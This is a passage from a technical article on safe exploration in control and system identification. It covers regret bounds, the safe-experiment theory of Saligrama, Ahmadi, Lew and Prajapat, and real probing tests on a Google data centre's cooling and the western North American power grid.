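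Let ρ = 0.5 and w = 1, with inputs between 0 and 1 and an initial reserve of 1. The measurement noise has variance 1, and the cost per step is x² + p² + q². Without control, the state settles at 2, for a cost of 4 per step. Cancelling the drift reduces the cost to 1 per step. The learner can gain about 1 nat of information before it commits, so by Saligrama's theorem its long-run regret is at least 0.55 per step.

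In this version the inputs can't be negative. Saligrama also proves linear regret for a version that allows positive and negative inputs. Each step there draws the square of the input from the reserve, so reversing an input uses more of the reserve instead of restoring it.

### When safe experiments can be repeated

Learning must fall short if the available information is bounded, and it can still fail if the information is unlimited. The learner may need different experiments for different rival models, with no single safe policy that covers them all. It may also know enough to switch controllers but have no safe way to do so.

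Saligrama proves that a learner can approach the best performance under a stronger condition. The learner must have a cautious experiment that is safe, reveals something about the unknown parameter every time, and returns the system to a common state from which the next experiment is also safe. The loss from being too cautious must also shrink as the estimate of the parameter improves.

His example is a car that repeatedly drives towards a wall and has to stop in time. Each run starts at distance D from the wall. The learner chooses the initial speed v, which is also the reward, and then brakes fully. The stopping distance is v²/(2θ), where θ is the unknown strength of the brakes, so the highest safe speed is √(2Dθ). Each stop gives a noisy measurement of θ. Braking keeps the car safe and provides the data, so the learner doesn't need to add perturbations.

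The learner sets its speed using the lower end of a confidence interval for θ. Saligrama's simulation uses D = 1, θ = 1 and measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The learner initially knows only that θ is between 0.5 and 1.5, so it starts at a speed of 1.00, while a driver who knew θ would choose 1.41. After 100 runs, the interval extends about 0.19 on either side of the estimate, which allows a speed of about 1.27.

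The loss per run is proportional to the width of the interval, which shrinks like √(log T/t). Regret over T runs is therefore of order √(T log T). A driver who always used the initial speed would lose 0.41 per run indefinitely.

Certainty equivalence fails badly here because a learner that treated the average measurement as the true θ would overestimate the brakes half the time. More data make the overshoot smaller but no less likely. The chance of at least one overshoot is 82% by the eleventh run.

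### What this means for random pushes

A random-sign warm-up learns for much the same reason as the braking experiment. In the running example, the baseline restores the margin after every push, so information grows in proportion to time. If we treat the noise as Gaussian, each step with a push of 0.25 gives about 0.032 nats of evidence against (1.0, 0.4), the corner where the best gain is unsafe. The learner would collect 18.4 nats in about 575 steps, but collecting that much evidence against parameters closer to the true ones would take longer.

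Saligrama's recovery theorem does not directly cover this case, because it assumes a single unknown number and an exact return to a common state. But he places the constrained-control results of Dean, Li, Schiffer, Hutchinson and their colleagues in the same category, because safe operation keeps providing information in all of them.

The warm-up fails if the pushes use up a margin that the baseline cannot restore. Suppose the pushes in the running example came from a separate thruster with a fixed fuel supply of 10, and each push used δ² of it. N pushes would use Nδ² of fuel, so Nδ² could never exceed 10. Because the standard error of b depends on Nδ², it could never fall below 0.091 whatever the size of the pushes, which is hardly better than the initial uncertainty of 0.1.

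If a negative push restores the reserve that a positive push used, the order of the signs determines whether the reserve runs out. With independent signs, the running total drifts further from zero over time, to about 8 in either direction after 1,000 pushes of 0.25, and eventually exceeds any fixed reserve. If the learner instead follows each random push with its opposite, the total never exceeds the size of one push, and the learner keeps gaining information about b.

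### How small must the initial uncertainty be?

All these results assume that the learner has a safe way to start. Schiffer and Janson call an uncertainty set *feasible* if some controller, which may learn as it goes, keeps the expected state within its limits with high probability under every model in the set. Their warm-up requires slightly more: a known controller that remains safe when the learner adds small random pushes. These can be random signs or draws from any other known distribution with mean zero and constant variance, scaled down by log T, provided the resulting inputs are safe with high enough probability.

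For the running example, we can work out the largest square of models that allows a safe start from anywhere in the safe region. Let the square have its centre at (a, b), and let the safe region be |x| ≤ X. At the edge, a single input has to bring the expected next state to within X - 0.5 of zero for every model in the square. Checking the corners shows that such an input exists only if the sides of the square are at most

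2b(1 - 0.5/X)/(a + b)

| Safe region | Largest side of the square |
|---|---|
| \|x\| ≤ 0.7 | 0.20 |
| \|x\| ≤ 1.0 | 0.36 |
| \|x\| ≤ 1.5 | 0.48 |
| \|x\| ≤ 3.0 | 0.60 |

With |x| ≤ 1.5, leaving room for pushes of 0.11 reduces the largest side from 0.48 to about 0.46. This is still much larger than the 0.178 from Schiffer and Janson's sufficient condition, which has to cover controllers designed for any model in the set, not just the centre.

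A learner that starts at zero may be able to handle a larger square, because it can rule out some models before the state gets near the edge. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) shows that learning during the experiment can determine whether safe identification is possible. The result is for systems without noise in which the next state is Ax, where x is the current state and A is an unknown matrix. The learner repeatedly chooses a starting state and observes the next one. Both must lie in the safe region for every matrix that is still possible.

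In one of their examples, both state variables must stay between 1 and 3. The diagonal entries of A are between 1 and 2, and the other two are between 0 and 1. The only starting state that is safe for every such matrix is (1, 1). Suppose the system moves from there to (1, 2). The first row of A must then be (1, 0), but the second could be anything from (0, 2) to (1, 1). The state (2, 1) is now a safe starting state, and starting there moves the second variable to 2 if the second row is (0, 2) or to 3 if it is (1, 1). A learner that had to choose all its experiments in advance could only repeat (1, 1) and would never find A.

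When linear inequalities define the safe region and the uncertainty set, an algorithm by Ahmadi and colleagues either finds the matrix A exactly or proves that no safe sequence of experiments can identify it. The algorithm solves linear programs to look for a safe starting state that is not a weighted sum of the states already tried. If no such state exists and several matrices remain possible, A cannot be learned safely, because linearity already determines the outcome of every safe experiment from the earlier results. A system with n state variables needs at most n experiments.

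Safety over an unlimited number of steps requires more prior knowledge. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if the safe region is bounded and the safe starting states fill some volume, the uncertainty set must be bounded too. The set also cannot contain any matrix with an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value, because the system would then eventually leave the region from almost every starting state.

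A small amount of extra uncertainty can therefore rule out learning. In an example with two state variables, Ahmadi and colleagues add an unknown nonlinear term whose size is at most γ times the size of the state. An area of starting states is safe when γ = 0.04, but only the origin is safe when γ = 0.06. This is because one possible matrix shrinks some states by only 5% per step, and the larger nonlinear term can make them grow instead. A system that starts at the origin stays there, so the only safe experiment gives no information about the dynamics.

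## Does the method work on nonlinear and physical systems?

In the running example, every push moves the only state, the baseline can correct the push one step later, and the learner measures the state directly. Larger systems often lack at least one of these properties, and most are nonlinear. Engineers have still learned useful models from small test signals in a working data centre and on large power grids. But they seldom choose the sign of each push by a simple coin toss, and their safety limits usually come from experience rather than a proof.

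### Several state variables

Suppose the heated room has a neighbour without a heater, whose temperature y follows

y(t+1) = 0.8 y(t) + 0.1 x(t)

A push of 0.25 moves x by 0.125 at the next step and y by 0.0125 at the step after. If the coefficient 0.1 were zero, no push could move y, and we could learn how fast the second room cools only from noise or a change in the weather. The heater could not correct that room's temperature either, so safety there would depend on the temperature settling by itself. Engineers call a system *controllable* if its inputs can move the state in every direction, given enough steps.

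Even in a controllable system, undoing a push can take several steps. For example, suppose a cart's velocity can change by at most 0.5 per step, and its position changes by its velocity. At a velocity of 1, the cart needs a distance of 1.5 to stop. A push of 0.25 raises the velocity to 1.25 and the stopping distance to 2.25, which leaves 0.75 less room before a wall. The same push on a cart at rest takes up only 0.25. The safety check therefore has to cover the whole path back, as it does in the method of Lu and colleagues.

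The learner may also be unable to measure part of the state. A thermometer measures the air in a room, for example, but the walls also store heat. If h is the wall temperature, and we leave out noise, the room follows

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + c h(t)

h(t+1) = d h(t) + e x(t)

Solving the first equation for h and substituting gives

x(t+2) = (a + d) x(t+1) + (ce - ad) x(t) + b u(t+1) - bd u(t)

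The learner uses two readings and two inputs in place of the hidden temperature, so it has to estimate four coefficients instead of two. It can separate the effects of the two inputs only if the pushes are persistently exciting of at least order 2. Random signs meet this condition.

If noise w(t) enters the air temperature, the error in the last equation is w(t+1) - d w(t), and x(t+1) also contains w(t). Least squares still estimates b correctly, because the latest sign is independent of everything before it, but its estimates of the other coefficients are biased. Including more past readings reduces the bias.

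Hidden states also reduce the safety margin. If the walls could raise the next air temperature by up to 0.05, the largest safe push in the running example would fall from 0.25 to 0.125, and if they could raise it by 0.1, no push would be safe.

### Why small pushes give a local model

Near an operating point, any smooth system behaves almost like a linear one, with a and b equal to the slopes of its dynamics at that point. A warm-up with small pushes estimates these slopes, but they can be quite different at other operating points.

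A pendulum is a simple example. Gravity pulls it back in proportion to the sine of its angle. Within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of hanging straight down, the sine differs from the angle itself by less than 0.2%, so a linear model fits almost perfectly. At 1 radian, the linear model overstates the pull by 19%. When the pendulum is upright, the model predicts the strongest pull, but the true pull is zero. Data from small pushes near the bottom contain almost no evidence of this error.

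A learner that knows the pull is proportional to the sine of the angle only has to estimate the pull's strength, and that estimate holds at every angle. The pushes alone give no information about distant states, so a learner that doesn't know the form of the dynamics has to visit other states and needs a safe way to do so.

### Exploring until the task is safe

Lew and colleagues' robot, which explores until it can carry an unknown payload safely, uses some of both. Its model represents the unknown part of the dynamics as a weighted sum of features, which a neural network computes from the state and input. Lew and colleagues train the network in advance on many simulated systems. On the real robot, only the weights in the sum change. Because the model is linear in these weights, they have an error ellipse like the one for a and b.

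The planner first looks for a path to the goal that is safe for every model in the ellipse. If there is none, it plans an exploratory path that is also safe for every model and ends back in the safe set where the robot started. Among such paths it prefers those with a large sum of

½ log(1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

where φ is the vector of features at a step and Λ is their information matrix. This quantity is large when the features point in a direction with little data.

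Besides a controller that keeps the robot in its starting set, the guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The features can reproduce the true dynamics exactly.
- The initial range of weights is wide enough to contain the true ones with a stated probability.
- The noise is bounded.

The risk of ever breaking a constraint is then at most the level the engineer permits, and the robot reaches the goal if a safe plan to it eventually exists. Lew and colleagues do not prove that exploration will produce such a plan.

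The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that glides without friction and carries a payload of unknown mass and balance. Each entry in the table shows how often the robot reached its goal without breaking any constraint in 250 random problems. Where a risk limit applied, it was 10%.

| Method | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Random features instead of learned ones | 59.6% | 54.4% |
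| Planning as if the average model were correct | 19.6% | 37.2% |

The full method met its 90% target, but only narrowly when noise was high. Lew and colleagues attribute the failures in the second row to features that could not represent the dynamics. With low noise, raising the permitted risk to 50% left the success rate at 93.2%, which suggests that statistical error caused few of the remaining failures. Lew and colleagues suspect that the planner caused them, since it estimates the range of possible paths from a finite sample of models and can miss extreme paths. The theorem assumes that the planner's range is exact.

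They also ran the method on a 16 kg robot that floats on air over a granite table, with thrusters of at most 0.4 newtons each. In one run, the first exploratory path used almost no force, because larger forces could have broken a constraint under some of the remaining models. That path revealed the table's slight tilt, and two more with larger forces revealed the robot's inertia. The robot then reached the goal safely. A version that ignored model error hit obstacles. Some runs of the full method never found a safe path to the goal, for example because noisy measurements had distorted the model or the gas tanks were too empty. In those runs, the robot kept exploring within its starting set.

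### Guaranteeing that exploration succeeds

In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) point out that Lew and colleagues do not guarantee that uncertainty shrinks, and provide such a guarantee themselves. They model the dynamics with a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the next state from similar past situations and gives an uncertainty range for each prediction.

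Their planner considers only paths that are safe under every remaining model and end in a known safe set. It picks one that would visit a highly uncertain state under at least one of those models. If the system follows that model's prediction, the learner gets data from the uncertain state. If it deviates by more than noise can explain, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the path, and the learner has data from there too.

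Prajapat and colleagues assume that the dynamics are smooth, with a known bound on their complexity, and that the noise is bounded. They also assume that some controller can steer the system between any two states in the safe set within a fixed number of steps, whichever of the models not yet ruled out is true. Under these assumptions, with high probability, the system stays safe throughout and exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. By then the learner has found essentially every safe plan it can reach by gradually changing plans it already knows are safe, but it cannot find safe plans that can only be reached through unsafe ones.

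Noise limits the accuracy. Exploration stops when no safe path leads to a state with uncertainty above

ε_c + L_w S (ε_c + η)

where ε_c is a tolerance that the engineer chooses, η is the noise bound, and L_w measures how quickly the uncertainty changes from state to state. S is the sum of (L + L_w)ᵏ for k from 0 to H - 1, where H is the number of steps in a plan and L is the most that one step can magnify a difference between two states. With H = 20, L = 0.7 and L_w = 0.1, the noise adds about half of η to the threshold. With L = 1.1 it adds about 19 times η. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for systems that magnify small differences.

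Their second algorithm, SageDynX, explores only where better knowledge could noticeably improve performance. It always keeps a safe path back to the safe set but doesn't have to take it, and it stops when the performance it can guarantee is close to the best that any remaining model allows. This version also requires an accurate model inside the safe set from the start.

In simulations of a drone with six state variables and a racing car with four, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of two alternatives, averaged over ten runs. The first alternative never updated its model. The second explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before switching to its task, much as a warm-up does. This is some evidence against a separate learning phase when only part of the dynamics matters. But the second alternative sought out uncertainty everywhere, whereas a random-sign warm-up stays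 close to normal operation and incurs less regret per step. Prajapat and colleagues report no tests on hardware.

### Three hours in a data centre

The clearest test of a random warm-up on a working plant comes from a Google data centre. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) controlled the fans and water valves of many dozens of cooling units. For three hours, each fan speed and valve position followed its own random walk. Every 30 seconds it changed by an amount drawn uniformly between fixed limits, and it had to stay within a range that past operation suggested was safe.

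They then fitted a linear model and used it to plan the controls, again every 30 seconds. The model predicts each temperature and pressure from the last five readings and control settings nearby, using past readings in place of states that no sensor measures. Units with the same surroundings share coefficients. Three hours give only 360 time steps, but each step provides data on the shared coefficients from many units.

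Lazic and colleagues compared this model with two others. They trained one on a week of ordinary operation, which is 56 times as much data as this model had, and the other on three hours of certainty-equivalent control without exploration. Each model controlled the cooling for about a day. The table gives the average cost of power and water when temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

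| Water supply | Server load | Random exploration | A week of ordinary data | Certainty equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler | Lower | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| Warmer | Lower | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| Cooler | Higher | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| Warmer | Higher | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |

The model from random exploration had the lowest cost under all four conditions. The ordinary data have the same weakness as the baseline data in the running example. The existing controllers held the cooled air at a fixed offset from the water temperature, so a model could learn that offset instead of the effect of the fans and valves.

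Lazic and colleagues estimate that the new controller saves about 9% of the cost of cooling the server floor compared with the existing controllers, partly because it could hold temperatures slightly higher. The existing controllers were still cheaper when the water was cool and the load was low. With about one day per model and no repeated trials, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance or to conditions that the comparison did not match. The advantage over certainty equivalence is harder to explain that way because it was at least 18% under every condition.

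Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training a cooling controller by trial and error in a simulator instead. This cannot overheat a server, but the controller's performance depends on how well the simulator matches the building.

### Probing a power grid

In a large power grid, generators in one region can swing against those in another, with each swing lasting about one to five seconds. Engineers call this pattern a *mode* and measure how quickly it dies out by its *damping*. With 10% damping, each swing is about half as large as the one before, and with 1% damping, it is 94% as large. On 10 August 1996, growing swings split the western North American grid into four islands (Trudnowski, 2026, *Thirty Years after 1996*).

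The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission network in the north-west, measures these modes by varying the power on a direct-current line from Oregon to southern California. *Initial Results in Power System Identification from Injected Probing Signals* (Zhou, Pierre and Hauer, 2006) analyses such a test from June 2000 using a *subspace method*, which builds a model with hidden states from recorded inputs and measurements. *WECC Dynamic Probing Tests* (Trudnowski, Pierre and colleagues, 2008) describes later tests that lasted several hours and combined three kinds of signal.

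| Signal | Size | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom variation | ±10 to ±20 MW | 20 to 40 minutes |
| Sine waves, square waves and sweeps | ±125 MW | Short bursts |
| Switching on a large braking resistor | 1,400 MW | 0.5 seconds |

Hauer, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2009), in *Use of the WECC WAMS in Wide Area Probing Tests*, report that probing at ±20 MW roughly doubled the grid's natural noise but barely interfered with operations. They found that estimates of the modes were much more accurate during probing than from ordinary fluctuations, although the grid's response to the weakest signal was too small to notice. They consider probing an effective alternative to the braking resistor.

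The trade-off between size and duration from the running example helps explain why. For the resistor, the signal's squared size times its duration is 980,000 MW²·s. A signal that spent 40 minutes at ±20 MW would reach 960,000 MW²·s. The comparison is rough because the two signals enter the grid at different places and the actual probing signal, a *multi-sine*, was not always at its peak. A multi-sine is a sum of sine waves whose frequencies the engineer can choose to match the modes. Pierre, Zhou and colleagues (2010) study how to design such signals in *Probing Signal Design for Power System Identification*.

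Some modes hardly respond to this input. In *Validating Model-Based Analysis of the British Columbia Modes using Measurements*, Follum and Trudnowski (2025) looked for two modes centred on British Columbia in four probing tests between 2022 and 2024. Only one of them appeared, though it did so in every test. They could estimate the second mode in only two of eight larger disturbances, both caused by the braking resistor. Their best hypothesis is that the second mode exists but is well damped and hard to excite, in which case it would not threaten reliability.

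### From probing to control

Engineers have also used probing to design a controller that damps the swings. A version from the 1970s, which relied on local measurements, damped its target mode but destabilised another, and the operators eventually shut it off. Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues (2019), in *PDCI Damping Controller Test Results and Project Summary*, describe a successor that compares the grid's frequency at two distant places.

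Before and during the controller's development, engineers ran nearly 100 tests with the feedback switched off. Schoenwald and colleagues report that the results confirmed and refined the simulation models and helped to tune the controller. In tests from 2016 to 2018, the line's response was consistent and linear, so a linear model was adequate for signals of this size. The controller ran unattended for a month in 2018, with a supervisory system to prevent it from reducing the damping. Trudnowski reports that the controller is not operating as of August 2026, although routine probing continues after more than two decades.

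Operators in Great Britain and Australia use a newer kind of probing to measure *inertia*, the resistance of a grid's frequency to sudden change. *Active and Localized Measurement of Grid Inertia* (Enas and von Meier, 2025) presents a system in which a capacitor bank or a battery adds a 5 MW sine wave to the grid. In a 50 Hz grid whose rotating machines store 200 gigawatt-seconds of energy, an imbalance of 5 MW changes the frequency by about 0.6 millihertz per second. A wave with a five-second period therefore moves the frequency by about 0.5 millihertz in either direction. Sensors across the grid measure this response, and averaging over many cycles reduces the noise. One sine wave is enough because the main unknown is a single number.

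On average, 27% of the inertia the system measured in Australia was "hidden", meaning it came from sources outside the conventional count. Enas works for the company that sells the system, so an independent check would be useful. NESO, the British grid operator, compares the method to sonar in *‘Sonar of the power grid’* and also uses GE software that estimates inertia without injecting a signal.

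### Where practice departs from theory

None of these operators derived the size of the signal from a set of possible models. In the data centre, they based the limits on past operation and capped how far each control could move in one step to protect the hardware. Lazic and colleagues suggest that an engineer without such records start with a narrow range and widen it gradually. On the western grid, engineers kept the signal close to the level of natural noise and analysed its effects in real time. These precautions are sensible, but they give no probability of a violation, and a range that was safe in the past may be unsafe under unusual conditions.

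Grid operators also keep testing, whereas a warm-up ends. The theory assumes that a and b never change, but a grid's dynamics depend on what is connected to it. Trudnowski notes that when Alberta disconnects from the western grid, the most troublesome mode slows from about 0.38 to 0.34 swings per second and its damping falls. A model from before the disconnection would then overstate the grid's stability. Lazic and colleagues expect that a cooling system in long use may also need further exploration as conditions drift. Their controller keeps updating its model, but only with readings that the model predicts badly, so that long periods of steady operation do not swamp the more informative data.
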